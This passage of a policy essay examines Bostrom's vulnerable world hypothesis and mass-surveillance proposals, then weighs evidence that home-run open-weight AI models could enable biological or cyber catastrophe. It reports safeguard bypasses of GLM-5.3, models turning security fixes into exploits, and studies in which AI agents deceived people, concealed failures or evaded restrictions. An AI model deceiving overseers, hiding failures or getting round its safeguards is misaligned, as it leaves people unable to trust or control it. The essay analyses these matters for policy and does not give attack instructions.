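Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody has good grounds to be confident that it is false.

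A civilisation could be vulnerable in four ways, and they call for control over different people.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | Whose conduct matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes too easy | "Easy nukes", made from glass, metal and a battery | Individuals and small groups |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain strong reasons to use destructive force | "Safe first strike", where the side that launches nuclear weapons first escapes retaliation | States |
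| 2b | Many people each do a little damage, and it adds up to devastation | "Worse global warming", with a rise of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C | Large numbers of ordinary polluters |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk and causes a disaster by accident | "Surprising strangelets", where a physics experiment turns the Earth into strange matter | Whoever decides to run the experiment |

Type 1 gives the strongest reason to watch individuals. In Type 2b, governments can usually deal with polluters afterward, and it does not matter much if a few escape. For Type 2a, Bostrom thinks more domestic surveillance could make things worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states with firm control over their own people.

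Whether a technology creates a Type 1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to use and how much damage each use does. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb with a year's work, terrorism would become more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a germ that kills billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years, because one successful attempt would be enough to destroy it.

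### Four ways to make the world safer

Bostrom considers four responses: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, policing far more effectively, and strengthening global governance. He rejects halting all research, since permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. But he favours slowing the most dangerous research and speeding up protective work, such as monitoring for disease outbreaks.

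Changing motives would help less than one might expect. Suppose an invention lets an average person kill at least a million people. Bostrom thinks it may be roughly as likely that each user could kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could then lie anywhere across several powers of ten. Halving the number of willing attackers prevents devastation only if the number needed falls between the old total and half of it. A halving covers about 0.3 of a power of ten, so if the possibilities span three to six powers of ten, it helps in only

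0.3 ÷ 6 = 5 per cent to 0.3 ÷ 3 = 10 per cent

of cases, which matches the estimate in the paper.

That leaves policing and global governance, and Bostrom thinks a Type 1 vulnerability may require both. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, one country without effective controls would endanger all the others. He writes that a state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, would resemble a failed state that shelters terrorists. On this view, the Fourth Amendment and the European privacy rulings could become threats to other countries.

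### The freedom tag

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive preventive policing might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI programs classify what the wearer is doing. If the programs detect something suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the feed and can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them, and both software and people monitor the officers. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of how people could misuse the system.

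Encryption would offer little protection, because the authorities could watch what people type and see on their screens. Even if the bookkeeper unplugged her network cable, the camera around her neck would record her clients' tax returns.

Bostrom estimates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, watching the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. For the population of 2019, the sum is

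$140 × 7.7 billion ≈ $1.1 trillion a year.

That was about 1.2 per cent of world output at market exchange rates, and less than 1 per cent after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. The $140 is an assumption about future technology, and the paper does not break it down into equipment, staff and data storage.

He also considers a milder version, in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tag. Another option he discusses is to build the full system but leave most of its powers unused until an emergency. He takes this idea seriously because a scientific paper or blog post could make mass destruction easy with only hours or days of warning, while a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. But he admits that such a system would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", a tyranny that someone only has to switch on.

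### What Bostrom claims

Bostrom presented these ideas in a talk in Vancouver in April 2019, and some reports made it sound as if he was campaigning for the tags. Futurism wrote that he thought mass surveillance "will be necessary". The Oxford student newspaper Cherwell ran the headline *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*. When Cherwell asked him about the argument, Bostrom replied that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". It argued that a general ability to survive black balls would require very effective preventive policing, supported by mass surveillance, as well as better ways to solve global coordination problems. He conceded that surveillance and global governance had "huge downsides".

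Bostrom argues that surveillance would protect against many possible vulnerabilities, and that this is a reason to want it whose strength is "roughly proportional" to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Someone who thinks the probability is 10 per cent therefore has about ten times as much reason as someone who thinks it is 1 per cent. Bostrom says he has not judged whether this reason outweighs the reasons against surveillance. The dangers he lists include despots who become harder to overthrow, majorities that leave unpopular people nowhere to hide, and a public that grows cautious and bland because everything is recorded.

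Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade who prefers other remedies, defends Bostrom on this point. His paper *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* says it is clear that the measures Bostrom discusses become more oppressive only in proportion to the threat. That is a fair reading, but the dangers of surveillance do not shrink as a black ball becomes less likely. Even if the urn contains none, people who have built the system still pay for it and risk its abuse.

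### How very small chances add up

The argument for Type 1 depends on the law of large numbers: an act that almost nobody would commit becomes likely if enough people are able to commit it. Let N be the number of people capable of mass destruction and p the chance that each of them attempts it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one attempt is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With a million capable people and a one-in-a-million chance for each, that comes to

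1 − 0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ 63 per cent.

There would be one attempt a year on average, but some years would have none and others several. Changing either number would change the result sharply.

| Capable people | Chance that each attempts it in a year | Average attempts a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.001 | 0.1 per cent |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5 per cent |
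| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5 per cent |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63 per cent |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | more than 99.99 per cent |
| 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 | more than 99.99 per cent |

The risk here depends only on the average number of attempts, so cutting the number of capable people to a tenth lowers it as much as making each of them a tenth as likely to act. If only one attempt in ten succeeded, the 63 per cent chance of an attempt each year would become a 9.5 per cent chance of a successful attack each year, or about 63 per cent over a decade.

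Nobody knows the value of p, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. The first successful attack might inspire others, raising everyone's chance of attacking. On the other hand, people with a skill that takes years to learn may mostly have careers and families to lose. Combining the number of trained biologists with the whole population's rate of violence would then make the table overstate the danger.

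The same arithmetic shows how reliable surveillance would need to be. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a group that no punishment could deter. In a world of 8 billion people, that is more than 8,000. If each could destroy a city, a system that stopped 99 per cent of them would still miss more than 80. If there is one real plotter per million people, a system that wrongly accuses one person in 10,000 would accuse about 100 innocent people for each plotter. Bostrom expects that after losing a few great cities, the public might well support locking people up at that ratio, though people would be right to ask first whether the system was as accurate as its operators claimed.

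### Few people want mass destruction

Critics reply that very few people want to end civilisation, and that those few are seldom competent. Terrorists usually have political aims, so a government may be able to bargain with or deter them. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that Bostrom cites as having sought nuclear and biological weapons, had trained scientists and plenty of money, but it never made an effective biological weapon. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed about a dozen people.

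Aum's failure is good evidence that mass destruction was hard in the 1990s, when a group needed skill, money and organisation as well as the desire to kill. A Type 1 technology would remove most of those requirements. Bostrom's argument therefore requires only a few willing attackers, but it depends on a technology so easy to use that even incompetent people could manage it. Critics can reasonably ask for evidence that such a technology is coming.

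Nielsen argues that past safety could mislead people who think that if an easy way to destroy the world existed, somebody or something would have stumbled on it by now. Chance explores only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange matter, he says, while people who understand how something works can search for a weapon directly. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains. Fire would be almost unknown there, and its inhabitants would have no reason to fear it until they learned enough chemistry to start a blaze that might consume everything. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations for this example.

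### Defences may keep pace

A defence can turn a black ball into a grey one. Better vaccines, masks or air filters could make an engineered virus much less deadly, and Nielsen points out that fire is easier to live with where there are fire brigades and fire-resistant materials. The Friendly World Hypothesis, his name for the optimistic view, holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make its own destruction almost inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are now. He thinks many technology enthusiasts assume this without defending it. No experiment can settle in advance whether this or the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, because both concern every technology people might ever invent.

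A defence can't protect people until it reaches them. In early 2020 scientists designed a Covid-19 vaccine within days of reading the virus's genetic code, but large vaccination campaigns began about eleven months later. A defender may also have to protect everyone continuously against an attacker who has to succeed only once.

By Bostrom's definition, a Type 1 vulnerability exists only when devastation is extremely likely, so there is none if masks or vaccines would prevent the devastation. Critics who point to such defences sometimes overlook this. Their objection is a reason to think the hypothesis less probable. By Bostrom's own principle of proportion, that weakens the case for surveillance, especially against threats such as germs, where protection could improve a great deal.

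### Surveillance could become the catastrophe

The most serious objection is that the remedy could be as bad as the danger. Twentieth-century governments killed tens of millions of their own people without having cameras around everyone's necks. A government with the full system could find its opponents before they organised, so it might last much longer than earlier tyrannies. If that government ruled the world, no free country would remain for people to flee to or learn from. Bostrom accepts that a bad world government could mean "game over for political progress".

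Suppose the hypothesis has a 10 per cent chance of being true, devastation would follow if nobody acted, and surveillance would prevent half of such disasters. It would lower the chance of devastation by

0.10 × 0.5 = 5 percentage points.

If the system raised the chance of an equally terrible and lasting tyranny by more than 5 points, it would do more harm than good, even without counting the ordinary loss of privacy. Nobody can estimate either figure well, but someone who accepts a rough guess about black balls should accept an equally rough guess about tyranny.

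Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one that a frightened government would launch in a crisis, reducing the total risk of tyranny. He also suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies must agree before the system operates, and officials see only the information they need. The first reply is plausible after a disaster, when governments sometimes build surveillance systems in a hurry. It is less convincing beforehand, because a working system would also be ready for the first government that wanted to misuse it. The second resembles Buterin's three signatures, which would apply to every chip alike. A system for finding plotters, however, has to single people out.

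Nielsen considers Bostrom's response extreme and suspects there are other ways out. He still asks whether engineers and lawyers could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while keeping people at least as free as they are today. By "provably" he means very strong safeguards, with mathematical proof where possible. He is encouraged that Apple and Google, which know an enormous amount about people, have done little harm with it compared with the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. But Apple has no power to arrest its customers, as he partly acknowledges, and they can buy another phone. His idea is a research question for now, with no design to test.

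Ćirković worries that surveillance would also create some of the people it was meant to stop. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, loses faith in humanity, and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance radicalises people, whose threats then justify more surveillance.

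A novel is weak evidence of how often oppression drives people to violence, although people who have suffered under brutal governments do sometimes turn to it. If, as Bostrom suggests, halving the number of would-be destroyers cuts the risk by only 5 to 10 per cent, doubling it should raise the risk by a similarly small amount. Oppression would have to double their number several times to cancel the benefit of a surveillance system that worked, but a system that missed many plotters could easily leave the world worse off.

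### Powers that find other uses

Governments that built the system to stop mass murder would have strong reasons to use it for lesser crimes, since they would already have paid for most of it. The searches of Sacramento's electricity records are a small-scale example of the same temptation.

Two of Bostrom's arguments are in some tension. His argument about black balls supports only the power to stop acts that an overwhelming majority strongly condemns. But when he suggests that the Panopticon could save money overall, he assumes it would also be used for ordinary law enforcement, which would reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. A legislature that allowed only the narrow use would lose those savings and have to pay the full cost of protection against an event that might never happen.

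A written limit on surveillance would help, but officials who wanted to exceed it would also control the information that could reveal the breach. An international system would face another problem, because governments disagree about whether a peaceful protest or a religious meeting is a crime.

### More modest alternatives

Ćirković proposes two measures that governments could start now. The first is to map the space of possible technologies, much as strategy games show players which inventions lead to which, so that researchers can foresee a black ball and avoid developing it. The second is to reduce the appeal of totalitarian movements and help people leave them. He presents these as additions to Bostrom's list and does not claim they would be enough.

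A detailed map of the most dangerous inventions would help anyone who wanted to build them, so its makers would have to keep parts of it secret, a problem Szilard would have recognised. A rough map would be less risky, and governments could still use it to decide where to spend money on defences.

Bostrom recommends starting with narrower measures. He would have governments check the backgrounds of staff in some biological laboratories, track important materials and equipment, and protect whistleblowers. They could also have a few closely monitored companies make DNA, instead of letting anybody buy a machine that does it. These steps would burden some scientists and businesses but would not require officials to watch people at home. He warns that the measures would cover only some of the possible dangers and might stop working as technology spreads.

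### When the argument reaches individuals

For Bostrom's reasoning to justify watching private individuals, and not only states or companies, a technology would have to meet several conditions at once:

- One person or a small group can cause the harm, without the resources of a state or a large company.
- The harm is great enough, or the method easy enough, that the likely number of successful attacks would devastate civilisation.
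- The materials, equipment and knowledge are already so widespread that governments cannot control a scarce ingredient or a few suppliers.
- Punishment afterwards would come too late or would not deter the people most likely to act.
- Defences cannot limit the damage in time.
- Officials can recognise the preparations, tell them apart from innocent activity, and intervene before the attack.

The last condition is easy to overlook because a technology can be very dangerous without giving observers anything useful to look for. Bostrom himself raises it when he asks how long an attack would take to prepare and whether observers could distinguish the preparations from behaviour nobody wants to forbid. If they could not, watching everyone would greatly reduce liberty and save few lives.

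The conditions also distinguish between the test controls. If a dangerous AI system needs hundreds of powerful chips, governments can watch the companies that own them, and Bostrom's argument does not justify more than something like control B. If a model on a home computer could help someone make a deadly virus, the user might still need to order DNA, and a check at the supplier would catch attackers whether or not they had used a model, without inspecting anyone's prompts. On this reasoning, a monitor in the bookkeeper's graphics card is necessary only if the computer is the last point at which anyone could stop an attack. Whether any current AI model comes close to creating that situation is an empirical question that Bostrom's paper does not address.

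## How strong the evidence is that privately run models could cause catastrophe

Bostrom's argument would justify watching people at home only if they could do something there that might devastate civilisation. Researchers can partly check whether AI makes this possible by testing models.

The right thing to measure is marginal risk, the danger a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it. A model that explains how to grow a virus adds little if a textbook explains it equally well. What people could do without a private copy of a model also depends on the rule being judged. Control C would require a licence to hold dangerous weights, but people without a licence could still use search engines and online chatbots. A copy at home therefore adds danger only if it gives help that those services don't, so someone whom ChatGPT would refuse might gain a lot from one.

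In September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, as Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. The 2025 version of that framework reserved the level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. But OpenAI keeps Astra's weights private, so nobody can run it at home, and its rating is at most a hint of what downloadable models may be able to do later.

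### What a person can run

The main limit is memory. A model with one trillion weights, stored at 4 bits each, needs

1,000,000,000,000 × 0.5 bytes = 500 gigabytes,

plus some working space. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, so an owner would need at least 16 of them. Some desktop computers avoid this by giving the processor and the graphics chip one large shared memory. In March 2025 Apple began selling one with 512 gigabytes for about $9,500, which is only just enough. Memory has become more expensive since then, so a buyer in late 2026 should expect to pay more, if she can find such a machine on sale.

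GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a more manageable size. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it has 320 billion weights, which Z.ai published under a permissive licence.

| Model | Memory at about 4 bits | Hardware that can hold it | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer, 30 billion weights | 17 GB | One 24 GB card, such as an RTX 4090 | $1,600 at the card's launch in 2022 |
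| GLM-5.3 Flash, 320 billion | 160 GB | Six RTX 5090s, or a desktop with 256 GB of shared memory | $12,000 for the cards or $5,600 for the desktop, at 2025 list prices |
| A model with 1 trillion | 500 GB | A desktop with 512 GB of shared memory, or a server with eight H100s | $9,500 for the desktop in 2025; over $200,000 for the server |

According to the programming blog jyn.dev, just about anyone with "a bit of savings" can run GLM-5.3 Flash day and night. At these prices, that is roughly true in a rich country. Even the server would reach only control B's lower limit of eight H100-equivalents.

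A home machine would run the largest models slowly. Kimi K2, a trillion-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2025, uses only about 32 billion of its weights for each token, so the computer has to read about 16 gigabytes per token. Apple's desktop reads about 800 gigabytes a second, which limits it to

800 ÷ 16 = 50 tokens a second.

Real speeds are lower, perhaps half that. This is fast enough for a conversation but slow for a program that works by itself for days.

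### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. On its index, which combines many benchmarks, the average gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

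In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking skills, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, matched a closed model from February on 70 short tasks and one from November 2025 on simulated attacks against whole networks. UK AISI measured only hacking skills and warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. It also declined to predict whether open models would match the large jumps that closed models had made since April.

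Estimates for the next model, GLM-5.3, differ. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that it was six to seven months behind on cyber tests. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports a US government estimate of around four months. Public benchmarks may also understate the gap in general ability. *How far behind are open models* compares them with private tests and concludes that the gap is almost twice as wide as they suggest, which would raise Epoch AI's estimate from four months to nearly eight. But it notes that private testers often use outside companies to run open models, and that poor hosting may make those models look worse than they are.

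Models small enough to run on a home graphics card are further behind, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that they matched the best closed models within a year.

If the trend continues, these lags can be used to estimate roughly when a capability will arrive. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September 2026. A lag of four to seven months would put an equally capable open-weight model between January and April 2027, and one that runs on a single graphics card might follow by about September. By the same one-year estimate, models that run on home cards should have matched the closed models of mid-2025 by the summer of 2026. Researchers used those closed models in the largest published laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices with biology.

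### Biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 153 people around Boston who had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together imitate how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was of a type that laboratories use to carry genes into cells and that is not known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the safety filters turned off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the people who judged the results did not know who had used a chatbot.

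Four people with chatbots (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) finished the three central tasks, which was the main outcome. Chance easily explains the difference. The chatbot group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The chatbot group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. But the chatbots often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

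The trial could easily have missed a real effect, because so few people finished. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In a later analysis that combined all the tasks, the researchers estimated that chatbot users were about 1.3 times as likely to finish the central sequence, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.35.

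What 1.3 means for marginal risk depends on how many people try and how often they would succeed anyway. Suppose 1,000 people a year tried to make a dangerous virus, and 1 in 10,000 would succeed without AI. That would be 0.1 successes a year. If the trial's more precise figure of 1.32 applied to the whole project, AI would add

0.1 × 1.32 − 0.1 = 0.032 successes a year,

or about one every 31 years. At the top of the range, it would add one every seven years or so. The 1,000 and the 1 in 10,000 are invented, and a model that encouraged more people to try would add to the risk even if it gave them no useful help.

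The experiment also left out much of what an attacker would need to do, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. It may understate the danger in other ways, because models have improved since then and someone with biology training might get more out of them than a novice. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

Tests of knowledge look more alarming. UK AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models exceeded its baseline for PhD-level experts by up to 60 per cent on open-ended chemistry and biology questions, and outperformed experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. But models that scored well on biology benchmarks gave the Boston novices modest help at best, so a high score does not show that a person can use the model's advice.

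The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that this open-weight model answered sensitive biological questions much more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested. CAISI did not measure whether the answers were correct, so the result is evidence of weak safeguards, which the owner of an open-weight model can remove anyway.

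A model on a home computer could plausibly give a novice modest help with laboratory work. The evidence that such help could lead to a pandemic is weaker, though the possibility has not been ruled out. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with the models of 2026, with open-weight models, or with trained biologists attempting difficult tasks.

### Cyber attacks

The evidence on hacking is much stronger. An attack program either works or fails, and a model needs no laboratory skill to try it thousands of times on a copy of the target.

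Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests.

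The open model GLM-5.3 built complete working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on a public benchmark of flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs web programs. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users because of its hacking ability, built 56 (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026). The difference of six could be due to chance. Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits when customers distrust open ones, but a government test also supports the concern about GLM-5.3. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at building attacks, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

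Anthropic's researchers also tested the smaller Flash model, which a determined individual could run at home. They gave it public information about two flaws, one in Chrome, and it combined them into a working attack. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing, which cost $20.40 at Z.ai's online prices. Because both flaws were already known, people who had installed the latest updates would probably have been safe.

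Updates do not always arrive in time. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code that fixes a flaw before users receive the new version, and an attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had GLM-5.3 try this for six Firefox releases in September and October, and it succeeded with all six. A person only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on the computer and steal saved passwords.

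Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the researchers had already spent more than $100,000 developing their method. An amateur with $1,000 could not have done this from scratch, though anyone who obtained a finished setup could reuse it. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after roughly the same spending. The researchers told Mozilla about a second flaw that the most recent attacks relied on, and Mozilla fixed it in late October.

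Breaking into a browser is only one step in attacking an organisation. Irregular, a security research company, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage scenarios, and the model completed three of them at least once. Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical. High scores on such tests can overstate a model's ability. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another Irregular test, in which memorised code contributed to about 80 per cent of the bug-finding successes the company examined. A model that remembers a published bug may be much less useful against software with no published bugs.

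Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The attack has 32 steps, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. The network had deliberate weaknesses and no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The test is therefore good evidence about attacks on small, badly protected networks but weak evidence about attacks on well-defended ones, such as a bank's.

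None of these tests used a model that fits on the bookkeeper's card, and none reproduced what a person could do on a computer at home. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips, at 8 bits per weight instead of 4. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each simulated attack. At 25 tokens a second, a home desktop would need

100,000,000 ÷ 25 = 4,000,000 seconds, or about 46 days.

The real time would be shorter, because this kind of program spends many of its tokens rereading earlier text, which is faster than writing. Still, UK AISI estimated that the same run with GLM-5.2 cost only $46 at the developer's online prices, which many attackers would choose to pay.

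The tests also do not show how a cyber attack could cause a catastrophe on the scale that Bostrom describes. The 2017 NotPetya attack, often called the costliest in history, did about $10 billion of damage, when world output was about $81 trillion:

$10 billion ÷ $81 trillion ≈ 0.012 per cent.

Bostrom's economic threshold is a halving of world output for over a decade, which would take about 4,000 times as much damage every year. Economic damage is an incomplete measure, since an attack on a power grid in winter could kill people directly. Even so, a catastrophe on that scale would require many very large attacks to succeed together, or one to cause damage that engineers could not repair for years.

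Open-weight models can certainly build working attacks on widely used software, with little human help once someone has prepared the setup. It is plausible that criminals will use them to do serious harm, such as shutting down hospitals. An attack that devastates civilisation has not been ruled out, but nobody has shown how one person with a home computer would cause it.

Some people fear instead that an AI system will escape its operators' control. In September Reuters found at least 20 studies and evaluations in which programs built on Chinese models had deceived people, concealed failures or tried to get around restrictions. The Straits Times adds that there was no evidence that any of them had escaped. Deception in a test makes an escape easier to imagine, but it is weak evidence that a model on one graphics card could survive and spread by itself.

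### The argument over publishing weights

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. More than 270 had signed by 3 August. The left-wing news site Truthout criticises the letter in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, and says the signatories asked the government to pay for datasets and testing tools, widen access to computing and avoid restrictions that might slow development. Many signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that people need to run them. But the models do have real benefits, and UK AISI, which does not sell models, lists private hosting, lower costs and safety research that outsiders could not do without the weights.

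The Cato Institute argues that the government should address AI's security risks in general and not single out open models. Cato is right that closed models can also cause harm. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test, an attack that Cato wrongly attributes to Anthropic's Claude. Cato also cites a January study in which open models reached more than 90 per cent of closed models' capabilities. Those capabilities are a good reason to value open models, but they also make it harder to argue that the models are too weak to be dangerous.

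Cato's argument leaves out the fact that a developer cannot recall published weights. UK AISI therefore calls the release of a highly cyber-capable open model a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Defenders can use the same weights as attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the July attack, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, calls this overstated. He thinks companies should not publish dangerous capabilities at all, because a hospital cannot change its methods in a week as a ransomware gang can.

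The Firefox experiment supports both men's views. The model found a flaw that Mozilla then repaired, but it could also build an attack in 12 to 48 hours, and Firefox and Chrome send out updates only once a week. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models will help attackers or defenders more. To settle that, researchers would need to count successful attacks on real organisations before and after models like GLM-5.3 came out, and identify which attackers had used them. An attacker who runs a model privately leaves no log with an AI company, so the attacks most relevant to a rule on home computing are the hardest to count.

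## Whether a control would work, and whether a milder one would do

If freely downloadable models help criminals hack hospitals, a legislature has a reason to act, but its rule must still pass the proportionality test. The rule must be suitable, meaning that it would reduce the danger at least somewhat, and necessary, meaning that no milder measure would reduce it as much.

### Taking back a published model

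In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would involve and whether anyone could implement it. A complete ban would have to stop developers from publishing the models, make hosts delete the files, make cloud companies refuse to run them, and make people who already have copies destroy them. The first three duties fall on companies, but the fourth reaches the bookkeeper, and officials have the least power to enforce it.

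Copying is quick. On an ordinary 100-megabit home connection, her 16.8-gigabyte file takes

16.8 × 8 × 1,000 ÷ 100 = 1,344 seconds, or about 22 minutes.

The 160 gigabytes of GLM-5.3 Flash would take about three and a half hours to download, and either model fits on a memory stick. Weights are also hard to get back once they leak. In early 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA models only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody posted them where anyone could copy them. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies kept spreading.

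Developers also build new models from old ones. Rakuten AI 3.0, launched in March as Japan's largest model, was built on DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model. People discovered this from its configuration files, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Lawmakers who banned a model would have to decide whether the ban covered models built from it, and officials would have to recognise those models.

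One country's ban does not bind another country's developers. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, Khawam explains, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable came back on 1 July, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2, which Lawfare says it marketed as a model any business could download and run on its own hardware. The order worked because Anthropic runs its models on servers it can shut down, but nobody can shut down GLM-5.2 that way.

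A US rule issued in January 2025 took into account that restricting exports of a closed model achieves little when people can download a stronger one for free. The rule, which the next administration dropped, restricted exports of the most powerful closed weights. It exempted open-weight models and, as the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg point out, any closed model less powerful than the best open one.

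Beijing can stop a Chinese developer before it publishes, and may start doing so. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that since 16 October, Chinese companies have had to register exports of the AI technologies on a draft control list. What counts as exporting a model is less clear, since a model is not a physical item. Shivam reports that the draft covers models with at least two trillion parameters, which would leave out the 320-billion-parameter Flash. But the draft might still cover a smaller model, because it also includes models that rank in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards.

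Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks people give up too easily on banning dangerous models. Writing for Tech Policy Press, he argues that bad actors would have to get the weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these. He adds that governments around the world ban guns even though some criminals still get them. He expects a ban to drive dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies and users would not want to go. He thinks the real gap is companies and servers outside American jurisdiction, and he wants to close it by cooperating with China.

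The easiest way around a ban on sharing a model is to copy the file from someone who already has it, and the ban would mostly deter people who were never going to hurt anyone. But some dangerous people are lazy or unskilled, and making the file hard to find would stop a few of them. A ban on sharing therefore passes the suitability stage if the government claims only that fewer people will get the model, and later than they otherwise would. The delay helps more against some dangers than others. Software companies can use the extra months to repair flaws, leaving fewer to attack by the time people get the model, whereas instructions for growing a virus do not go out of date in the same way.

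Rules on hardware miss people too. The six home cards that can hold GLM-5.3 Flash add up to

6 × 0.4 = 2.4 H100-equivalents,

so their owner would have nothing to declare under control B, whose register starts at 8 at the lowest. Control D, a monitor or kill switch in every consumer graphics card, would at first miss every card that people already own. If owners replaced a fifth of their cards each year, the share of today's cards still running after three years would be

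0.8³ ≈ 51 per cent,

and anyone planning an attack could keep one or buy one second-hand. D would also have to cover more than graphics cards. More than thirty new laptop models can run models of roughly 120 billion parameters without any outside server, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, because their main chip combines a processor and a graphics unit.

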